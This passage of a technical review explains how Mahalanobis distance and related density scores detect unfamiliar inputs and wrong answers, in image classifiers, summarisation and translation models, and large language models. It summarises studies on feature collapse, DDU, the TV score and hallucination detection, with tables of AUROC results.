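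Both additions have settings to tune, and in the main experiments Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 familiar pictures and 1,000 from the unfamiliar source used in the test. Developers rarely have such a sample, so Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with adversarial examples, which are familiar pictures altered to fool the classifier. The AUROC for detecting house numbers fell only from 0.991 to 0.955 with a network trained on CIFAR-10. With one trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.984 to 0.844, and the share of house numbers caught dropped from 92% to 42%. The method still beat ODIN under the same conditions.

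The method also detected adversarial examples well, and it still worked when the training set was small or had many wrong labels. Anyone with a trained classifier could add it without retraining. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) called it "the new standard" for detecting anomalies with such classifiers.

### The directions that do the detecting

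Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted the original explanation for this success. The features of real classifiers tend to spread out from the origin in a different direction for each class, so a covariance shared by all classes should fit them badly.

Researchers ranked the directions in a network's feature space by how much the CIFAR-10 training data vary along them. The network has 512 features, but a linear layer needs at most nine directions to tell the ten classes apart. A simple classifier that used only the top nine directions was right 94.1% of the time, the same as one that used all 512. With only the other 503 directions, accuracy was 20.5%.

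For detecting house numbers, by contrast, the top nine directions were less useful than the rest. The top nine alone gave an AUROC of 0.881. The full score gave 0.939, and so did a version that ignored the classes, fitted one Gaussian to all the photographs and dropped the top nine directions. Familiar photographs hardly vary along the remaining directions, so the Mahalanobis distance magnifies deviations there, and house numbers vary more along them.

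The formula for the class probabilities shows how this can happen. Expanding the squared distance produces a term hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, which is the same for every class. It cancels when the classifier compares classes but remains in the distance. A picture can therefore be very far from all the training data without any change in the label or the classifier's confidence. This makes the distance useful alongside that confidence, and Kamoi and Kobayashi got better results by combining it with ODIN. But much of the score comes from information that the classifier hardly uses, which is a weak basis for predicting whether the label is right.

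### When a new object lands on a known one

The 503 spare directions helped with house numbers because the network happened to process house numbers differently from photographs. Nothing in its training ensures that it will do so for other kinds of pictures. Discarding differences that do not help separate the known classes can even improve a classifier's accuracy. Feature collapse occurs if an unfamiliar object differs from a known one only in those discarded ways.

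Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs, but the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. When they plotted the features, the points for dogs fell almost entirely on top of those for cats. Fur, legs or a face are probably enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have all of these.

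*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates feature collapse in two dimensions. The training data formed two separate clusters, one per class, and a grid of points covered the rest of the plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and it placed one marked point that was far from both clusters in the middle of a class.

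They mainly studied deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can become less certain with distance from its training points, so it should be good at spotting unfamiliar inputs. But the usual training objective includes a penalty that shrinks as the features of different examples become more alike, which encourages collapse. One such model classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 93.6% accuracy but distinguished them from images of house numbers no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

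### Training a network to keep its distances

If collapse is the problem, one remedy is to make the network preserve distances. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the distance between their features should stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂).

The lower bound keeps the model from mapping different inputs to the same point, and the upper bound keeps tiny changes in an image from causing large changes in its features.

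A common way to encourage both is to combine residual connections with spectral normalisation. A block with a residual connection adds a correction g(x) to its input x, giving x + g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales the weights during training to limit how much each layer can stretch distances. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L < 1, the block multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L.

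This guarantee is weak in a deep network. With L = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance by a factor of a thousand or stretch it by a factor of 58. In practice, researchers often set the limit too high for any lower bound to hold. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, for example, used a limit of 3 per layer in an experiment with handwritten digits because that value worked best in validation.

Its method, DDU, trains a classifier with these two ingredients and then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, this time with a separate covariance for each. The mixture's density at an image's features indicates whether the image is familiar. For familiar images, the softmax entropy indicates whether the image is ambiguous, as with a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. DDU needs no unfamiliar images for tuning.

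DDU performed about as well as an ensemble of five separately trained networks, which takes five times as much computation to run. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, DDU's AUROC was 0.979 for house numbers and 0.913 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.977 and 0.921 for the ensemble. Results were much weaker for a classifier trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set of unfamiliar pictures. DDU scored 0.594 with one network and 0.632 with a wider one, while softmax entropy was at chance and the best ensemble scores were 0.555 and 0.580.

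It is less clear how much of this comes from preserving distances. In the study by van Amersfoort and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.498 for the collapsed model and 0.959 for the constrained one, but the two models also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports a cleaner comparison of the same residual network trained with and without spectral normalisation. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC was 0.979 with it and 0.961 without. For CIFAR-100 against small ImageNet pictures, it was 0.831 with and 0.781 without, and for CIFAR-100 against house numbers there was no difference. Spectral normalisation helped in two of these three comparisons, but the ordinary residual network achieved most of the performance without it.

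The same paper also has one of the better demonstrations that density can track missing knowledge. In active learning, a model chooses which examples a person should label next, ideally those that will improve it the most. Starting with 20 labelled digits, a network trained by selecting the lowest-density examples reached 90% accuracy after 160 labels, while one trained by selecting those with the highest softmax entropy needed 245. The gap widened when the pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting by density led to 70% accuracy with 240 labels, but selecting by softmax entropy never led to much more than 50%, because it kept picking digits that remain ambiguous however much the network is trained. Low density was a good guide here because the missing knowledge was a lack of similar examples, and each new label supplied one.

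### Unfamiliar pictures and wrong labels

Most of these experiments tested whether a score could separate two datasets. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether it could separate right predictions from wrong ones, a task that depends on the classifier, unlike separating datasets.

They tested DDU and similar methods on pictures corrupted in 15 ways, such as with noise or blur, at five levels of severity. They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using corrupted photographs and a driving simulator. In the simulator, the training data came from midday and the test data included dusk and rain. The table shows AUROCs for separating right from wrong predictions. Dropout here means running one network several times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. SNGP is a distance-preserving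 network with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer.

| Score | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street photographs, corrupted | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

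DDU came last or nearly last in every test, well behind the softmax entropy that any classifier already provides. In the simulator it was slightly worse than guessing. Its classifiers were about as accurate as the others, so a poor network does not explain the result. A failure to notice the corruption does not explain it either, because *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* had tested density on the same corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, and density told them from clean ones better than the other single-network methods did.

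A score could do well at one task and badly at the other for at least two reasons. Like the misspelled question about France, a slightly noisy picture often gets a correct answer despite its low density. A classifier also often mislabels ambiguous pictures from the familiar source, and density doesn't detect these errors. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* showed this second problem directly in its experiments with digits, where clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities. DDU is meant to handle ambiguity with softmax entropy, so Postels and colleagues tested only half of the system. Their results still support the narrower conclusion that density alone is a poor guide to errors. SNGP, the only distance-based method in the study that performed about as well as softmax entropy throughout, takes its uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities.

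In experiments on rotated handwritten digits, Postels and colleagues also varied how strongly training enforced the constraints. If these methods worked because they preserve distances, stronger enforcement should have improved their scores. They found a clear relationship only for a method that instead requires the features to contain enough information to reconstruct the image. They suspect the problem is the distance being preserved, since Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of how similar two images are. By this measure, shifting a photograph of a cat by a few pixels can change it more than replacing the cat with a small dog.

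A more flexible density model does not clearly help either. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, compared networks that predict a distribution over class probabilities. Two of them modeled the density of the features with normalizing flows, but had no clear advantage over a simpler network without the flows. The researchers found that such density models can struggle even with a moderate number of dimensions.

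### What the features contain

When a distance score fails, either the features lack the necessary information or the score uses it badly. Li and colleagues separated these causes for four classifiers trained on ImageNet, two of them residual networks and two vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. For unfamiliar pictures, they used the textures and iNaturalist photographs from the Diffusion Transformer test, along with ImageNet-OOD, a hard set of ImageNet-style photographs of objects outside the 1,000 training classes.

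For each combination, they trained a linear classifier on features of both kinds of picture, labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, and tested it on new examples. They called it the oracle because a real detector has no labelled examples of the unfamiliar pictures it will encounter. The oracle still misclassified some pictures in the harder sets, so the features probably do not distinguish them, in which case no score computed from those features can either.

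The oracle gives only an approximate upper limit because it is linear. If unfamiliar features had the same average as familiar ones but twice the spread, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, while a distance score would detect many of them. The true limit may therefore be somewhat higher than the oracle's performance.

To measure the second cause, the researchers found the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar features together and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle, so the information needed to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs was mostly present in the features but obscured by differences unrelated to the task.

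A developer cannot choose these directions in advance, because choosing them requires the unfamiliar pictures. Directions chosen for one set also do not carry over to others. With one of the transformers, the 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it considerably worse on textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data. It improved detection with the residual networks on ImageNet-OOD, but it made little difference with the transformers and sometimes made detection worse.

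### A worse fit that detects better

The Gaussians that Lee and colleagues fitted are a proper density model, so their fit is measurable. Li and colleagues built this model for the ImageNet features of a residual network, then deliberately worsened the fit by gradually replacing the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which has equal variance in every direction. With each step, the likelihood of familiar pictures fell, but the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose.

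Suppose, for example, that familiar pictures have a standard deviation of 2 along one feature and 0.1 along another, with both means at zero. The fitted model gives a familiar picture at (0, 0.3) a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 and an unfamiliar one at (5, 0) only 6.25, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Replacing the fitted covariance with the identity matrix gives 0.09 and 25, which is the, correct order. If the familiar picture is instead at (4, 0) and the unfamiliar one at (0, 0.5), the fitted model ranks them correctly, with values of 4 and 25, while the identity matrix gives 16 and 0.25 and ranks them incorrectly.

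Distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images seems to be like the second case. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that most of the detection performance there came from the low-variance directions, and that using plain Euclidean distance lowered the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.893. ImageNet-OOD seems closer to the first case, possibly because its pictures resemble ImageNet photographs in style and differ mainly in content, although the two studies also used different networks and datasets. Fitting the familiar data more closely cannot show which case applies, because both cases have the same familiar data, so the two-density problem also arises in feature space.

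### Outliers, scale and pretraining

Showing the network some unfamiliar pictures during training can give it more useful features. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed with hamsters and mice. A related method trains the network to be uncertain about a large, varied set of outliers. This improved detection on most test sets but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of the familiar pictures, which the classifier should have been able to handle.

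Larger models and more varied pretraining help more broadly, because a network that has learned to tell many things apart keeps more of the differences that a detector might need. One test used the highest class probability as the score and set the threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet pictures. It wrongly accepted 70% of iNaturalist pictures as familiar with a standard residual network, and 45% with ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2 on internet-scale data. Across 54 models, higher accuracy on ImageNet generally went with better detection.

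However, progress was slow on ImageNet-OOD, the hardest set. Even with ViT-G/14, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect. The best practical score fell well short of the oracle, and choosing the right directions with hindsight would have closed much of that gap.

Above about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the choice of pretraining data mattered more. Some models were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD than others with nearly the same accuracy. Their pretraining had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come, and this made them better at flagging those pictures as unfamiliar.

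## Detecting a change of subject in text, and why mathematics is harder

A program that summarises news articles will sometimes receive a chat log or a forum post instead. Density should be good at detecting this, because the change affects the whole text and the developer has plenty of news articles for comparison. The 2022 paper by Ren and colleagues on summarisation and translation is strong evidence that it is. Its two models each did a single task and were small by today's standards, so the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest. But the researchers also tested whether the scores predicted output quality, which many studies of density leave out.

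### Summaries and translations

The summariser was PEGASUS, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, on BBC articles paired with very short summaries. The translator was a smaller network trained on pairs of English and French sentences. Both models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time. For each text, the researchers averaged the vectors in the encoder's final layer to represent the input and those in the decoder's final layer to represent the output.

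They then fitted separate Gaussians to the input and output averages. The summariser's reference data were 10,000 BBC articles with their human-written summaries, and the background data were 10,000 general web pages. Web pages don't come with summaries, so the team had the model write them. These summaries often have the defects that the model produces on unfamiliar text, so a defective output is closer to the background data and has a higher relative Mahalanobis distance.

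The table shows AUROCs for distinguishing BBC articles from five other kinds of text.

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity of the summary | Input, plain distance | Input, relative distance | Output, plain distance | Output, relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
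| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Relative distance detected the three non-news sets almost perfectly and still worked well on news from other publishers. Perplexity was much weaker. Its AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles was below 0.5 because the model's summaries of them tended to be slightly more predictable than its summaries of BBC articles.

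Perplexity can be high on a familiar article, because many good summaries are possible and any one of them is hard to predict. It can also be low on a bad summary that is just a stock phrase. Given an article about a man who fled the police by jumping into a creek, the model wrote "All images are copyrighted", a common failure on CNN articles. Such a phrase may be easy to predict, but it looks nothing like a real summary. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is why output distance did so well on summaries.

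In translation, the relative distance of the input had an AUROC of about 0.8 or higher on eight of nine unfamiliar sets, while the AUROC of perplexity ranged from 0.343 to 0.657. The exception was legal text, where relative distance scored only 0.389. Legal sentences shared more of their individual words with the training data than held-out sentences from the usual source did. The model also translated them better, averaging 0.781 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.674 for the held-out sentences. The low AUROC counts as a failure to detect a new source, but flagging the legal sentences would have discarded the model's best translations.

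In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated both sets of tests. On summaries they got a similar result, with an average AUROC of 0.884 for the plain distance of the input and 0.638 for perplexity. On translations, perplexity did about as well as distance. They argue that a source sentence allows few correct translations, so high perplexity there is more likely to mean that the model is in difficulty. This is plausible, but it does not explain why perplexity did so badly in the 2022 translation tests, where its AUROC for detecting texts about computing was 0.343, compared with 0.913 in 2026. Both teams trained their translation models on the same dataset but with different training settings, so the usefulness of perplexity may depend on such details.

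Hofmann and colleagues also found a weakness in averaging over tokens. Suppose each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text then averages to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate the two groups. Their method uses only familiar text to learn which tokens to give more weight. When detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles by their input states, it raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.975.

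### Choosing which outputs to withhold

Refusing every unfamiliar text would be wasteful, since the BBC summariser often does a decent job on articles from other publishers. Ren and colleagues therefore combined distance with perplexity to predict which outputs would be poor. The two scores are on different scales, so they converted each to a percentile rank among all the texts and added the ranks:

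combined score = percentile rank of perplexity + percentile rank of distance.

A summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance scores 125, while one at the 60th and 40th scores 100. To withhold a fifth of all outputs, a developer withholds those with the highest combined scores. The team also tried a linear regression that learned from examples of known quality how to weight the scores, and it performed about as well.

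People rated the quality of 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale of 1 to 5. The next table compares these ratings with the scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The signs are set so that a positive value means the score correctly predicts lower quality.

| Summaries of | Average rating | Perplexity | Input, relative distance | Output, relative distance |
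|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles | 3.5 | 0.256 | 0.015 | 0.053 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.1 | 0.186 | −0.033 | 0.177 |
| Reddit stories | 2.3 | 0.081 | 0.017 | 0.214 |
| Casual dialogues | 1.9 | 0.068 | 0.133 | 0.314 |
| All four together | – | 0.300 | 0.336 | 0.385 |

With 100 summaries, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.07 in either direction, so input distance was almost useless for ranking summaries from any one source. It correlated well with quality once the sources were merged, because the less familiar sources also had lower average ratings. A score that only identified the source would have predicted quality too.

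Output distance was more informative. It too was little help in identifying good BBC summaries, but it helped to rank summaries within the less familiar sources, perhaps because some of those summaries were visibly broken. Perplexity worked best on BBC articles and hardly at all on dialogues, which explains why combining the two measures helped. Over all four sources, the sum of perplexity and output distance had a correlation of 0.415, compared with 0.300 for perplexity alone. In translation, adding input distance to perplexity raised the correlation from 0.286 to 0.361.

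When the researchers used the combined score to decide which summaries to withhold, they withheld those of dialogues and Reddit stories first, and nearly all the news summaries remained until they had withheld 30%. For translations, distance alone was better than perplexity only when they withheld more than about 65% of outputs, which few developers would want to do.

The researchers also trained a classifier to tell the hidden states of BBC articles from those of web pages. It detected CNN and Daily Mail articles from their inputs with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.828 for relative distance. But its scores had a correlation of only 0.233 with summary quality over all four sources, compared with 0.336 for relative distance, so it was a worse guide to which summaries to withhold. The classifier gave similar scores to news from other publishers and to dialogues, although the model summarized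 the news much better.

### Tests on large language models

Large language models are harder to test in this way. Hofmann and colleagues note that the models' training data are so broad that clearly unfamiliar text is difficult to find. Researchers usually get around this by choosing the reference data themselves. For example, a bank might use its customers' past questions to define what its chatbot should handle.

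*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) found that LLaMA models of every size could detect text from a distant domain almost perfectly without fine-tuning. Only the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, also did well on text from a closer domain without fine-tuning.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used posts from internet newsgroups as the familiar text. With Llama 2, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 for detecting sentences from film reviews, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Length probably explains much of this, because short texts have higher likelihoods than long ones. For full film reviews, which are much longer, the AUROC was 0.755. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the newsgroup posts and used the ratio

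likelihood under the original model / likelihood under the fine-tuned model.

This raised the AUROC to 1.000 for both kinds of review. As with the likelihood ratios for images, the second model corrects for properties such as length that affect both likelihoods. The method also suits language models because many developers already have both the original and a fine-tuned version.

Zhang and colleagues also show why a developer might want such a detector. They asked a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics whether the United States has nuclear power plants. The model calculated that 60% of 50 states is 30 and answered "30". Here the unfamiliar subject did lead to a bad answer, because fine-tuning had made the model treat every question as a calculation.

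### When different problems have the same answer

In mathematics, problems that need very different methods can have the same answer. For example, 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4. The answers to very different problems therefore end up in nearly the same region of output space. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "pattern collapse". Because of it, a Gaussian fitted to the answers from one branch of mathematics also covers answers from others.

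Different mathematical answers often use the same few tokens, such as digits, decimal points and root signs. Across seven types of mathematical task, Wang and colleagues counted an average of 5,422 output tokens per task, of which only 58 were distinct. Samples of translations and summaries of about the same size had around 2,000 distinct tokens.

The questions are also hard to compare. The researchers used SimCSE, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, to compare "2+3+4=?" with other expressions. The similarity was 0.65 for "8-0+9=?" and 0.83 for the algebraic expression "x^2\*y^3\*x^4=?". A person would group the two arithmetic expressions together, but SimCSE seems to respond more to shared symbols.

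Wang and colleagues tested whether the collapse disappears when answers include written-out reasoning, as those of current models usually do. They used the worked solutions from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. They fitted a Gaussian to SimCSE vectors of solutions from one branch, such as algebra, and used distance from it to detect solutions from each of the others. AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.92 depending on the pair of branches, so longer answers did not make distance reliable. SimCSE does not solve the problems, so these tests do not show how the hidden states of a model that does would behave.

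### Following the distance from layer to layer

Even if the final positions are nearly the same, the paths to them might differ. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 32 layers, on simple arithmetic word problems from the MultiArith dataset. They averaged the hidden states over the output tokens at each layer and measured how far this average moved from one layer to the next. Up to about layer 20, familiar and unfamiliar problems looked alike. After that, the movement soon became small again for familiar problems but stayed large for unfamiliar ones. The researchers call the pattern for familiar problems "early stabilization" and believe that the model has largely finished working out a familiar problem by then.

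Their trajectory volatility score, or TV score, builds on this observation. It fits a Gaussian to the familiar answers at every layer, computes a new answer's Mahalanobis distance MD at each one, and averages the changes:

TV = (1/L) · Σ |MD at layer l − MD at layer l − 1|, summed over the L layers.

Suppose one answer has distances of 10, 12, 11, 12 and 10 at five successive layers, and another has 10, 18, 9, 17 and 10. Both end at the same distance, but the average size of the change between layers is 1.5 for the first and 8 for the second, so the second looks less familiar. But an answer that stayed at a distance of 40 throughout would have a TV score of 0, the most familiar possible, because the score measures only changes in distance.

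Wang and colleagues also give a proof that paths are more likely to differ when their endpoints coincide. They assume that the hidden states at different layers are independent, although each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The proof also does not show that unfamiliar problems should have more volatile paths than familiar ones, so only the experiments support the score.

The table gives average AUROCs for detecting five sets of MATH problems (distant) and five other sets of word problems (similar). GPT2-XL is an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

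| Score | Llama 2, distant | Llama 2, similar | GPT2-XL, distant | GPT2-XL, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
| Distance of the input | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Distance of the output | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| TV score | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

The TV score was clearly the best in every column. Distance measured on the output was worse than guessing for Llama 2 on similar problems, as pattern collapse would suggest. It still worked fairly well for GPT2-XL, so the collapse was not complete. The TV score also beat the other methods on multiple-choice questions, where every answer is one of four letters. However, the familiar data included only 600 problems, 240 of which were used for testing. Smoothing the score also gave inconsistent results, raising the AUROC to 0.965 for GPT2-XL on distant problems but lowering it to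 0.570 for Llama 2 on similar ones.

Newer studies support the idea that changes between layers contain information about a text's subject. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into features that people can often interpret. They recorded which features familiar texts activated at each layer of the Gemma 2 model. Checking new texts against these features gave an average AUROC of 0.845, and checking pairs of features from adjacent layers raised it to 0.916. The method did much worse with a smaller version of the model on a dataset of 150 narrow types of request, many of which activated the same features.

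Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found cases where such scores tend to rate unusual texts as more normal than normal ones. He summarised each text's path through a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with nine numbers, then used Mahalanobis distance to measure how far these were from the numbers for normal texts. Because differences in length can make a detector look better than it is, he compared texts of similar lengths. The distance detected changes of topic fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.792 on encyclopedia entries and 0.687 on news. But when the normal texts were harmless tweets and the unusual ones were hateful tweets, its AUROC was 0.444, although a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers.

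Saghir explains the reversal by splitting a group's average squared distance into two parts:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre.

The hateful tweets were centred farther from the reference data than the harmless ones, which added 0.38 to their average. But they were also more tightly clustered, which subtracted 2.08, so their average was lower. Image generators made much the same error with the house numbers that "sat inside" the distribution of photographs. Saghir also adapted the TV score to use the input instead of the answer, and it too ranked hateful tweets as more normal than harmless ones (AUROC 0.415).

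### From unfamiliar problems to wrong answers

Wang and colleagues also tested how well the TV score distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With Llama 2, its Kendall correlation with correctness was 0.161 when the test mixed familiar problems with distant ones, and 0.159 when it mixed them with similar ones. These correlations were about twice as high as those of the best other method, but still low. If half the answers were right, they would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.6, whereas the same score had AUROCs of 0.988 and 0.926 for detecting a problem's source.

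If the model had solved nearly all the familiar problems and failed nearly all the others, a score that separated the two groups this well would have correlated strongly with correctness. The low correlation therefore suggests that a problem's source was a poor predictor of whether the model answered it correctly. The grading may explain some of the low correlation, because it accepted any output that contained the correct answer somewhere.

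Studies of models that write out their reasoning have found better signals of correctness. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, report that the hidden states of correct and incorrect solutions follow similar paths at first and diverge late. They used this divergence to predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) also found the clearest differences near the end. In a reasoning model, the change from one layer to the next separated right answers from wrong ones at only a few depths, and in a model without reasoning training it hardly separated them. These results are a reason not to average over every layer, as the TV score does.

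By contrast, *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), which tracks probe outputs during reasoning, found that roughly the first 5% of the reasoning predicted mathematical errors almost as well as the whole. That early in a solution, the probes may be detecting that a problem is hard rather than that the reasoning has gone wrong. The signals carried over between categories of problem but not between datasets.

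## Mahalanobis distance as a detector of wrong answers

Detecting an unfamiliar subject helps only if unfamiliar subjects lead to wrong answers. Developers usually want to detect more directly whether a particular answer is wrong, and Mahalanobis distance has been a poor way to do this. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores across 12 combinations of four tasks and three open models. Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12. A third density score, robust density estimation, reduces the hidden states to fewer dimensions and then fits a Gaussian in a way that limits the influence of outliers. It was among the five worst in 7.

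### Four tasks and their labels

The models were Mistral 7B and the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In one task, they summarised a text, answered questions about a passage or turned structured data into prose. The answers came from RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators had marked every stretch of text that the source material contradicted or did not support. An answer with at least one marked stretch counted as an error, so a true statement could make an answer count as an error if the source material did not support it.

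The other three tasks come from HalluLens, a benchmark of what models remember from training. PreciseWikiQA consists of short questions based on Wikipedia pages. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each answer was correct, and the researchers excluded refusals. LongWiki requires long answers, which a language model splits into claims and checks against Wikipedia. Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of the share of its claims that are supported and the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32. An answer with 16 supported claims out of 40 gets 0.4 and 0.5, for a score of 0.44. Any score below 0.5 counted as an error. NonExistentRefusal consists of questions about invented things, and an answer is an error if it accepts that they exist.

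To compute the density scores, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all tokens in an answer. They fitted the Gaussian to the model's answers to 1,000 training questions from the same task, and the background Gaussian to general web text. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors, averaged over the three models. Sequence probability is the probability the model gives to its whole answer. Claim-conditioned probability also accounts for whether the tokens the model nearly chose would have changed the meaning.

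| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

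Counting tokens worked better than any density score on three tasks and as well as the best one on the fourth. No score was reliable on every task, and the rankings of the 46 scores were only weakly correlated between tasks, with average Kendall correlations of 0.09 to 0.13. The set of lowest-ranked scores varied less from task to task than the set of highest-ranked ones.

The models are old and small because RAGTruth has human labels only for a fixed set of answers from 2023-era models, and the researchers wanted to use the same models in every task. Larger models might behave differently. The automatic grading is less of a concern, since a second judge model produced much the same comparison between scores.

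### Why a wrong answer can look typical

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that density scores fail because a hallucinated answer is still sampled from the model. The network computes it the same way as a correct answer, so its hidden states need not look unusual. This fits the results on PreciseWikiQA, where Mahalanobis distance detected wrong answers no better than guessing. But it does not explain AUROCs well below 0.5, which mean wrong answers tended to lie closer to the reference data than right ones.

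One likely cause is that the researchers fitted the Gaussians to all the training answers, right or wrong. The models got 86–93% of the graded PreciseWikiQA answers wrong and accepted 83–96% of the invented things as real. If their error rates on the training answers were similar, the Gaussians mainly described wrong answers.

Suppose a single feature separates right answers, which follow N(0, 1), from wrong answers, which follow N(3, 1). If 80% of the reference answers are wrong, the fitted mean is 2.4 and the variance is 2.44. The average squared distance is then 2.8 for right answers and 0.56 for wrong ones, so the right answers look unusual. If the reference set contains only right answers, the averages are 1 for right answers and 10 for wrong ones, so the score identifies the wrong answers as unusual.

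On NonExistentRefusal, the distance had an AUROC of 0.26 with Mistral and 0.18 with the smaller Llama 2. Both models rarely refused, and refusals probably look quite different from descriptions of invented things, so the refusals were the outliers. The averages imply an AUROC of about 0.6 for the larger Llama 2, which refused 17% of the time. Refusals were still a minority for that model, so the share of errors cannot be the only factor.

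Answer length may partly explain why the AUROC was lowest on RAGTruth. Long answers should lie closer to the centre of the reference data, because an average over many tokens varies less than an average over few. Long answers also offer more chances for mistakes. With the larger Llama 2, the share of answers with an error rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

The mixture of tasks could have the same effect. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that the smaller Llama 2 made errors in 86% of RAGTruth's data-to-text answers, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Flagging only the data-to-text answers, and all of them, gave an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internal activity, reached 0.733 or 0.746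 depending on the version. If data-to-text answers lay near the centre, wrong answers would tend to have smaller distances than correct ones, even if the distance reflected only the task.

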